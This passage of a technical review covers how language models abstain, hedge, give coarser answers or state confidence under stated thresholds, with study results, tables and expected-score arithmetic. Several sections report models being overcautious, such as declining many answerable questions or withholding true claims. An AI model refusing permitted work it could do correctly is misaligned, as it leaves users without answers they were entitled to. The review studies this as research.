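These scores set an upper limit on how accurate the answers were. On the 0-to-1 scale, a model's lead over always abstaining equals its coverage times the difference between its attempted-answer accuracy and *t*. For Claude Opus 4.5 at 90%, that lead is −0.101, so its accuracy was about 80% if it answered every question and lower if it declined some. For the other three models, the upper limit is between 75% and 78%.

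The models may have been too sure of their wrong answers or may not have applied the threshold properly, but the scores can't show which.

### What following the rule requires

Moon lists three things a model needs in order to do well under a stated threshold:

- Abstaining must be a reply it can give.
- It must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

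A model that declines a question at every threshold may just be reacting to the mention of abstaining. So if a model abstains more often when the prompt includes a threshold, that is weak evidence that it follows the threshold.

Researchers can't observe the probability a model uses, but they can check whether its decisions are consistent. If that probability doesn't change with the threshold, a model that follows the rule won't answer a question at 75% that it declined at 50%, and its coverage won't rise as the threshold rises. A model can also pass these checks without following the rule, for instance by answering every question.

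### Naming abstention and changing the number

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three successive training stages of four open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked each checkpoint 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, once with Kalai and colleagues' wording and once with an added line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows abstention rates, including those of two larger models from an exploratory test.

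| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though under the rule a higher threshold should raise it. At 93% abstention, little further increase was possible, but Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 started much lower and still rose by only about three points.

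Other wordings also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence permitting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%, while a request to keep replies to a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Moon also tried the point penalties from the 2025 preprint, after correcting an error in them, and got 24%. The preprint listed a penalty of 2 points for a 75% threshold, but the penalty should be 3, because 2 points implies a threshold of 67%.

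With the added line, the models gave far fewer correct answers. When Moon told the checkpoints never to abstain, they answered about 47% of the questions correctly on average. With the line and a threshold of 50%, they answered only about 6% of all questions correctly. Their forced answers to the few questions they chose to answer were right about 85% of the time. Selecting the same number of questions by P(True) raised this to 89%, but the difference could be due to chance. The models could pick out their most reliable answers, but they behaved as if almost none reached the threshold, whatever the threshold was.

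Without the line, the decisions were also often inconsistent. On average, 13.5% of questions got a set of decisions that no fixed probability could produce, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. The share was 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. Moon notes that some of these reversals could be noise, and that stating a threshold might change how sure the model is.

### Giving the model the probability as well

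A model could fail at all this merely because it has no good estimate of its chances of being correct. To test for that, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, the model should submit at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

Moon scored the responses on a scale where a model that follows the rule exactly gets 1 and one that ignores the threshold gets 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that switched gradually around the right thresholds could score only 0.22, but 0.037 is still close to ignoring the threshold. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Some of these models can evidently compare two percentages but mostly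 don't when the prompt includes their own answer. This may be partly because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability.

Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 with the question and answer included, but their abstention on real questions rose by only about three points. Being able to apply a threshold to a probability they were given didn't lead them to apply one to their own answers.

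### Applying the same threshold from outside

Moon also applied each threshold outside the model, to P(True) scores recalibrated on graded answers to the same set of questions. Results are in points per hundred questions, using the penalty that matches each threshold.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: coverage / risk | Score | External threshold: coverage / risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 18% | 5 | 46% / 29% | 18 |
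| 75% | 9% / 16% | 3 | 17% / 18% | 5 |
| 90% | 8% / 19% | −5 | 4% / 11% | 1 |

When the required confidence was 50%, the external threshold released about 32 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with 6 when the requirement was stated in the prompt. The threshold's risk was also higher, which is appropriate when errors carry a small penalty. At 75%, the difference in score could be due to chance. At 90%, changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase the difference.

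The external threshold's advantage over the "I abstain" prompt line also depended on having graded answers from a suitable source. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the external threshold of 75% released 29% of the answers and scored below always abstaining, and about 28 points per hundred questions below the prompt line. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the prompt line by about 21 points at 50%, with no clear difference at 75%. The prompt line is a crude control, but it needs no calibration. In a separate test with OLMo 3 at 75%, a threshold calibrated on 100 graded answers did worse than always abstaining, while one calibrated on 200 did better.

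### Models that do use their confidence

Results for larger models are more favourable. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four options, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

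But GPT-4o's choice of which questions to decline was only slightly better than random. Without the fifth option, it got 63.7% of the questions right. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the rest. It therefore lost about 34 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, whereas withholding the same number of answers at random would have lost 36. The prompt caused some of the excess caution, because it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and advised that it was better to be safe. Abstention also followed models' verbal confidence, which predicted correctness less well than the option probabilities did.

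To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions it had answered confidently and over 25 it had answered hesitantly, all correctly, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference while the model read a new question should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. Across the range they tried, from subtracting to adding, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the change added about 30 correct answers and 29 wrong ones per hundred questions, which nearly cancel out at L = 1.

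The experiment shows that these internal states control abstention, but it is less clear that they represent confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for the abstain option. The difference between the groups could therefore partly be a tendency to abstain. If so, adding or subtracting that difference would almost inevitably change how often the model abstains.

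### How far GPT-4o follows an instructed threshold

Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to judge their confidence silently and to answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. In the statistical model they fitted to its decisions, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

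with both in percent. Solving for confidence shows how sure GPT-4o had to be before it was more likely to answer than not.

| Stated threshold | Confidence GPT-4o needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 96% |

Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 75% raised the model's actual threshold by about 14 points rather than 25, and the actual threshold was far too high throughout. Moon cites the same study's finding that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a stated threshold of 10%. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered nearly all of them. A user who lowered the number in the prompt to recover lost answers would have got only some of them back.

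### Why the studies disagree

One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues studied GPT-4o and open models with 27 to 671 billion parameters, whereas Moon's main results come from models with at most 8 billion. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because abstention rates in Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models changed by less than one point with the "I abstain" line. Kumaran and colleagues also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose.

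The format also matters. In multiple choice, abstaining is another numbered option, and Kumaran and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer, rate its confidence and compare the rating with the threshold. Moon's prompt states the rule in a short note after an open question. Even the step-by-step prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma can respond to a threshold if the prompt is worded suitably, but a user who writes an ordinary instruction has no reason to expect the same.

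The two studies measure different things. Kumaran and colleagues test whether confidence and the threshold each help predict abstention. Moon tests whether abstention rises as the rule requires and whether the decisions on each question are consistent. GPT-4o passes the first test, but it responds too cautiously to the stated thresholds to count as following the rule. The findings are compatible if models use some sense of confidence to decide when to abstain and a number in the prompt shifts that decision only partly or not at all.

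Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite problem in 11 frontier models. They stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer on school mathematics, medical exam and science questions, and asked the models to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates barely changed as the penalty grew. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right scores −910 points per hundred questions. The frontier models in the *Nature* case study did abstain more as the threshold rose. The difference may come from the questions. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and a model may detect that it can't recall one, while working through a mathematics problem nearly always produces some answer.

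### Training a model to follow the number

If prompting alone isn't enough, a developer could train the model to follow the threshold stated in the prompt. Most rewards for abstaining can't teach this, because they set one threshold for all users. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for an error, which makes any answer with more than a 10% chance of being right worth giving. In one version of their training, Qwen3 4B's correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4% of all questions, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. This tradeoff looks good for most users, but the reward is the same for every question, so it can't teach the model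 to guess for one user and abstain for another.

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get this flexibility by picking a penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each mathematics problem and writing it in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. This is probably because a model can earn a fairly good reward while ignoring the number. The five penalties average 3.6, so a model that treats every problem alike does best with a single confidence threshold of 3.6/4.6, or 78%. A model trained only at a penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one that had the penalty in its prompt.

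*Mitigating LLM hallucination via behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning. According to Moon, this left the model's decisions insensitive to the threshold, but applying a threshold to its confidence afterwards improved results.

Moon used supervised training instead. The examples taught OLMo 3 7B to answer every question when the prompt gave no threshold or told it never to abstain. At stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, they taught it to answer only if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 50%. It answered only 17% at 30%, although that threshold is looser, and 1% at 75%. Neither of those two thresholds appeared in training. At 75%, it declined to give about 95% of the correct answers whose estimated probability was above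 the threshold. The examples may have taught it two separate habits, especially since only 3% of the examples at the 90% threshold called for an answer.

Training on four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) worked better than training on two. The share of questions the model answered fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At thresholds it wasn't trained on, the model scored 8.4 points per hundred questions above always abstaining at 40%, 4.8 above at 60%, and level at 75%. This was a single training run with 1.5 times as many examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds. Applying an external threshold to the original OLMo 3 still scored higher at 60%, with 7.9 points. Qwen2.5 7B learned more from the two-threshold training than OLMo 3 had, with its score at the untrained 75% threshold rising from −5.4 to 8.8 points.

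Tying abstention to an instruction has an advantage over ordinary abstention training. When the prompt gave no threshold, the two-threshold OLMo 3 abstained 6.6 percentage points less often than before training, and its accuracy when told never to abstain did not fall. But abstention depended on the prompt's wording. Asking for a reply of a few words, with the 75% threshold still in the prompt, raised the share of questions answered from 1% to about 93%. The four-threshold version reacted similarly. When Moon expressed the rule as penalties of 1, 3 or 4 points, the two-threshold model answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

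## Partial, less specific and hedged answers

Moving a threshold, whether in the prompt or outside the model, still allows only a full answer or none, but a model can often get part of the answer right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. Its sampled answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year is right, but all three dates are wrong, because Bils was born on 1 December 1958. Replying "I don't know" would have avoided the error but withheld the year.

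Suppose a model has a 5% chance of naming the right day, a 70% chance of naming the right year and a 95% chance of naming the right decade. A less specific answer is worth less to the user, so let a right answer score *v*, where *v* is 1 for the full date and less for anything vaguer. An error still costs L. The expected score is *pv* − (1 − *p*)L, so answering beats abstaining when

*p* > L/(*v* + L).

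With *v* = 1, this is the ordinary break-even threshold. A vaguer answer is worth giving only at higher confidence. When L = 1, an answer worth 0.6 needs a 62.5% chance of being right, and one worth 0.3 needs 77%.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Value if right | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 5% | 1 | −0.43 | −0.90 | −2.80 |
| Year | 70% | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.48 |
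| Decade | 95% | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should abstain at all three penalties if it can only give the full date or say "I don't know", but it should never abstain if the other two answers are available. The values of 0.6 and 0.3 are invented, and those two answers would be useless to a user filling in a form that requires the full date.

The model could also offer two candidates with probabilities, such as "probably 1958 (70%), possibly 1959 (20%)". The user could then decide whether 70% is good enough, or check two years instead of searching the whole decade. This helps only if the percentages are roughly right.

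### Answering at a coarser level

Yona and colleagues designed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which adjusts an answer's level of detail without any training. It samples several answers to the same question, then uses a language model to extract what they have in common. For the three dates above, the result should be "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the reply is "I don't know". Taking more samples, or sampling with more randomness, tends to make the final answer vaguer and less likely to be wrong.

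To test DRAG, the researchers built a set of questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. They took 12,452 questions about people, places and works, looked up short descriptions in the Wikidata database, and had a language model write less specific versions of each answer. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers range from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. In a manual check of 124 questions, every generated answer was correct, but 6% of cases included an uninformative answer and 9% had a problem with how the answers were ordered by level of detail.

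The table shows the results for PaLM 2-M, a Google model. The last column is calculated by subtraction from rounded figures.

| Percentage of all questions | Wrong | Declined | Right but coarser | Right in full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answering | 50 | 0 | 5 | about 45 |
| Prompt permits "I don't know" | 35–37 | 20 | 5 | about 39 |
| DRAG | 35–37 | 7 | 20 | about 37 |

DRAG avoided about as many errors as the abstention prompt, but the share of questions it declined was 13 percentage points lower. Most of the additional answers were coarse. Its share of correct, fully detailed answers was about eight points lower than with standard answering, so some of its vagueness was unnecessary, as some abstentions are.

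DRAG can fail when the samples agree on something false. If every sampled date wrongly fell in 1957, the aggregated answer would be a confident error. DRAG still got more than a third of the questions wrong, and it needs several generations per question. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* applies the choice of specificity to long answers, and its thresholds carried over fairly well to new texts.

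### Measuring how much an answer tells

A score that accepts any true answer would give full marks to a model that said everyone was born on Earth. Yona and colleagues therefore report informativeness separately from accuracy. The most specific right answer scores 1, and an answer at level *i* in the list scores

e^(−λ(*i* − 1)),

where λ sets how fast the value falls. If λ is 0.69, the scores for Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Wrong answers and abstentions score 0.

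Yona and colleagues report that DRAG is both more informative and more accurate than standard answering. The claim about informativeness depends on λ. If a full answer scores one point and every coarse answer scores *w*, the rounded figures give standard answering about 45 + 5*w* points per hundred questions and DRAG about 37 + 20*w*. DRAG therefore beats standard answering only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half a full one, but it beats the abstention prompt if a coarse answer is worth more than about an eighth. If each error also loses at least one point, DRAG beats standard answering at any *w*, because it makes about 14 fewer errors per hundred questions.

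A model can also get a coarse answer right by guessing. Yona and colleagues point out that it could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Their manual check rejects answers such as "Earth" that need no information about the person, but it wouldn't catch this guess. They found that accuracy falls steeply for obscure subjects when only the specific answer counts, but levels off when coarser answers count too. They take this to mean that models know coarse facts about rare subjects. Some of those correct answers could instead be guesses from names, although users may not mind how the model got them.

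Lists of graded answers are hard to make for open-ended text. *Granuscore* (2026) proposes a measure of specificity that doesn't need such a list, and applies it to answers of up to five sentences. Correctness needs a separate grade, because a made-up date is as specific as a real one.

### Dropping doubtful claims from a long answer

A long answer contains many claims, and a model may be sure of most of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims until what is left is probably all true. Their method needs a confidence score for each claim and a few dozen answers whose claims people have checked:

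1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question. A claim's score is the number of these answers in which it appears.
3. For each checked answer, the researchers find its safe threshold, the lowest one at which no false claim survives there or at any stricter setting.
4. They rank the safe thresholds and choose one according to the target. With 49 checked answers and a target of 80%, they use the 40th lowest.
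5. For a new question, the system removes every claim that scores below this threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 49 checked ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 50. It therefore has a 40 in 50 chance, or 80%, of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case every surviving claim is true. More generally, with *n* checked answers and a permitted failure rate α, the method uses the threshold ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

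On biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the method kept about half the claims. On questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, where the claims are steps of a solution, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed a tenth of the claims. It removed around half the text from most biographies, rather than simply deleting the hard ones. For example, the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and three supposed award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

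These figures don't distinguish true removed claims from false ones, so they don't show how much correct information was lost. Some must have been lost, because removing a claim also means removing any that score lower. If four claims score 5, 4, 3 and 2 and only the one scoring 3 is false, removing it also removes the true claim scoring 2. The target is also demanding, since one false claim makes a whole biography count as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto tried allowing a small share of false claims but found little benefit.

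The guarantee holds on average over questions and over choices of checked answers, not for each answer or each threshold. The researchers had only 50 questions per dataset, and when they set the threshold on half of them, the share of fully true answers in the other half varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims.

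Removing claims one by one works badly for reasoning, because a later step may depend on a removed one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method with a graph of which claims depend on which, so that the remaining steps must also follow from each other. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which deals with scientific text, argues that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

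A developer can instead train a model to leave out doubtful claims. Developers make models helpful by training them on instruction data, which consists of example requests and detailed human replies. Some of those details are unfamiliar to the model, and learning to write them may teach it to invent similar ones. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe a method called UNIT-cut, which removes the unfamiliar details from the replies before training.

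To find the unfamiliar claims, they look at the words the model considered likely at each point. For a reply stating that Paris has 2 million people, "two million" would keep the meaning and "3 million" would contradict it. The score for each word is

probability of alternatives with the same meaning / probability of alternatives that have the same meaning or contradict it.

The method multiplies the scores across a claim and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. It then removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims.

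UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons, across two models and several mixes of training data. On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B trained on a full set of long answers improved from 50% to 71%, but its informativeness score fell from 15.6 to 10.0. For this score, GPT-4o compares each answer with one from a reference model and picks the more informative. The score fell in every comparison for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for the larger Qwen2.5 14B, so the loss isn't inevitable.

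GPT-4o was told to ignore whether the answers were true, which keeps informativeness separate from truthfulness but makes the fall in informativeness hard to interpret. An answer that loses ten invented details counts as less informative, although the user has lost nothing. With 71% of claims true instead of 50%, Llama could have written up to 29% fewer claims and still have given as many true ones. Counting the true claims per answer would show whether it did.

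### Flagging doubtful claims instead

When a model silently drops a claim, the reader can't tell that anything is missing. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains models to state what they are unsure of, as in "I am not sure when she was born". The model writes long answers, and GPT-4o splits them into claims and checks these against Wikipedia or a web search. GPT-4o then rewrites some of the false claims as expressions of uncertainty and reassembles the text, and the model is trained on the revised answers.

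A second round uses preference training to discourage needless hedging. For each question, an answer that hedges false claims ranks above the original, and the original ranks above an answer that hedges true claims. The table shows results for Mistral 7B on biographies, on questions about a range of topics (LongFact) and on subjects real chatbot users asked about (WildHallu). The last column is calculated from the others.

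| Claims per answer, before → after training | Right | Wrong | Hedged after training | Right claims lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

On biographies, this training is well worth the true claims it removes. The model wrote about 21 fewer false claims per answer and kept more than two-thirds of the true ones, whereas a plain "I don't know" would have lost them all. On LongFact, where 86% of the claims were already right, the same training removed about 2.7 right claims for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a right claim does good. The paper's conclusion that the training preserves the total information is too generous for LongFact, where answers lost 23%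 of their right claims.

Unnecessary hedges account for only part of this loss. *LoGU* asked the model a short question about each hedged claim. For Mistral, 81% of the hedges on biographies concerned facts it couldn't supply, but only 55% of those on LongFact did. The other 45% on LongFact, about 2.4 hedges per answer, concerned facts the model could give when asked directly or were too vague to count. The trained model gave 6.6 fewer correct claims per answer, so most of the missing claims were probably left out entirely, and a study that counted only mistaken hedges would miss them.

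Wu and colleagues' second method, UNIT-ref, trains the model on the original instruction data, with a list of the claims that their uncertainty score marks as doubtful added after the answer. If there are more than ten, the model instead learns to say that it is unconfident about most of what it wrote. Across the same models and data, the answers themselves showed no significant change in truthfulness or informativeness. The errors remain in the answers, so the method's usefulness depends on how accurately the list identifies them.

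The lists were poor. Wu and colleagues measure them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it left alone. The models scored between 50% and 55%, while flagging at random gives 50%.

Two separate weaknesses explain this, and better training can fix only the first. First, the models had only partly learned to report their own uncertainty. When the researchers graded the lists against the uncertainty score instead of the facts, balanced accuracy was between 57% and 72%. Second, the uncertainty score was itself a weak guide to the truth. Even with the best possible threshold, its balanced accuracy would have been only 57% to 66%.

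Suppose an answer has 40 claims, half of them false, and the list flags six false claims and four true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. A reader who ignored all ten flagged claims would still face 14 false claims among the remaining 30. The share of false claims would fall only from 50% to 47%, so it would hardly matter whether readers paid attention to the list.

More accurate hedges still depend on readers noticing them. In a human evaluation for *LoGU*, annotators found answers most helpful when the training aimed for about 20% hedged claims. They said that well-placed hedges drew attention to important facts that the model lacked, such as a birth date in a biography. With a target of 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. This is reasonable evidence that people like a moderate number of hedges, but the annotators only rated the answers and didn't act on them. Testing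 whether readers ignore hedges would require giving them a task, varying the hedges and counting their mistakes. *LoGU*'s hedges give even inattentive readers some protection, because "I am not sure when she was born" contains no false date, whereas a warning at the end of the text leaves the false date in place.

### Giving the answer with a stated confidence

A number tells the reader more than a hedge, if it is accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason about a question, answer it, assess its own uncertainty and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

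*Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with Che and colleagues' confidence reward, honest confidence earns the most. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The squared penalty matters because it has an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence but grows without bound. Under it, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would score about −0.23 on average, even if the model honestly reported 10% confidence. The model would do better to give up on the question and give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

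Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but two-thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares their model with one trained only to answer correctly. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

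| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other test sets, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other test sets, confidence reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first model's figures are consistent with it claiming about 100% confidence in every answer. With the confidence reward, the model answers almost as many HotpotQA questions correctly without having to decline any. It makes slightly more errors, but it states a confidence level with each one, which helps the reader judge how far to trust it.

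Low calibration error doesn't make these numbers useful. A model that attached "62%" to every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error of zero, but the number would be as uninformative as a vague answer because it wouldn't help the reader judge any particular answer. The average squared gap (*q* − *Y*)², known as the Brier score, is a better test because it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. A constant 62% would score 0.24, where lower is better, and the trained model scored 0.21. Its stated confidence was only modestly informative, with an AUROC of 0.69, meaning that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. The token probabilities of the correctness-trained model ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better, at 0.72, although they were far too high to take literally and did worse on the other test sets.

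On unfamiliar test sets, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the confidences also often added up to more than 100%, as if the model were 80% sure of 1958 in one reply and 70% sure of 1959 in the next. On HotpotQA, the sums stayed close to 100%, so offering two candidates with probabilities, as in the birth date example, should work best on questions like those in training.

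Producing the confidence takes fairly few tokens. Replies with the written assessment averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model trained only for correctness. Leaving out the assessment cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Saying what is missing

A model that cannot give even a partial answer can still explain why. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains models to do this on questions that are clear but have no answer as posed. For example, one question asks for *x*² + *y* but defines only *x*. The useful reply is that *y* is undefined, which lets the user supply its value.

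They started from Qwen2.5 3B and first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and explained abstentions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning followed, on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
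| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the explanation is right |

A small language model judged each explanation against a reference. The extra 0.7 points also change when abstaining scores higher than answering. Suppose a model would get a question right half the time if the question is answerable. If the model can explain the problem correctly, it should abstain once it is 60% sure that the question is unanswerable, but if it can't, it should abstain only once it is 83% sure.

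The results below are for the researchers' own test, in percentages of the answerable or unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, five examples in prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
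| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, five examples in prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

For more than half of the unanswerable questions, Abstain-R1 correctly explains why they can't be answered, which its base model almost never did. Liang and colleagues report that this didn't reduce performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the base model. However, the version trained without unanswerable questions got ten points more of the answerable ones right and declined almost none. By that comparison, Abstain-R1 could have learned to answer about half of the questions it wrongly declined. Without the −1 penalty, the model declined even more, 36% of the answerable questions.

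Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the reward for explanations. Five examples in the prompt raised the base model's rate of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%. Removing the reward but keeping the rest of the training lowered the trained model's rate only from 55.1% to 50.2%. A developer who can run the 32-billion-parameter model would do better to put examples in its prompt, because with them it explained more of the unanswerable questions and got more of the answerable ones right.

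The method also doesn't transfer directly to cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A question about Bils's birth date is answerable, so a model that hadn't learned the date would get 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for abstaining, which would train it to guess. To encourage useful abstentions for lack of knowledge, a developer would have to reward them on answerable questions too, for instance when the model correctly identifies which fact it is missing.

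*HonestLLM* (2024) covers a wider range of requests. Its dataset contains six categories of queries that a language model can't handle, and the researchers report more honest and helpful replies both with fine-tuning and without any training. These categories also concern what a model can't do more than what it has forgotten. When a model has forgotten a fact, the most useful addition to "I don't know" is often an offer to look it up.

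## Looking the answer up or passing the question on

When a model is unsure, a system with a search tool can look the answer up. It searches the web or a document collection, adds the passages it finds to the prompt and has the model answer again. Researchers call this retrieval. A system can also pass the question to another model. Either way, the system makes a second attempt, so the user of an overly cautious model may wait longer or pay more but still get a correct answer.

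### When looking up is the best choice

Suppose a user asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in 2022, and the model is 60% sure it was Wout Weghorst. It can answer, abstain or look the match up. Let *s* be the chance of a right answer after a search, *w* the chance of a wrong one, and *k* the cost of the search, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1. The expected score for looking up is

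*s* − *w*L − *k*.

In this example, a search lowers the model's score by 0.1. With a good source, the model answers correctly 85% of the time and incorrectly 5%, and abstains otherwise. With a poor source, it answers correctly 65% of the time and incorrectly 25%.

| Action | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Look up, good source | 0.70 | 0.60 |
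| Look up, poor source | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The good source is the best choice at both penalties. The poor source is still worth using at L = 1, but at L = 3 the model should abstain if it has nothing better. At L = 1, even the good source is worth using only if the burden of searching is below 0.6, and it might be higher for someone with little time to answer.

A good source also raises the confidence a model needs to answer from memory. If looking up has an expected score of *V*, answering from memory beats it only when

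*p* > (*V* + L)/(1 + L).

With the good source, this threshold is 85% at L = 1 and 90% at L = 3, compared with 50% and 75% without search. Below the threshold, the model should search, and it should abstain only if the search fails. The calculation optimistically assumes that the source is equally good for every question, but obscure facts are often hard to find as well as hard to remember.

### Training a model to ask for a search

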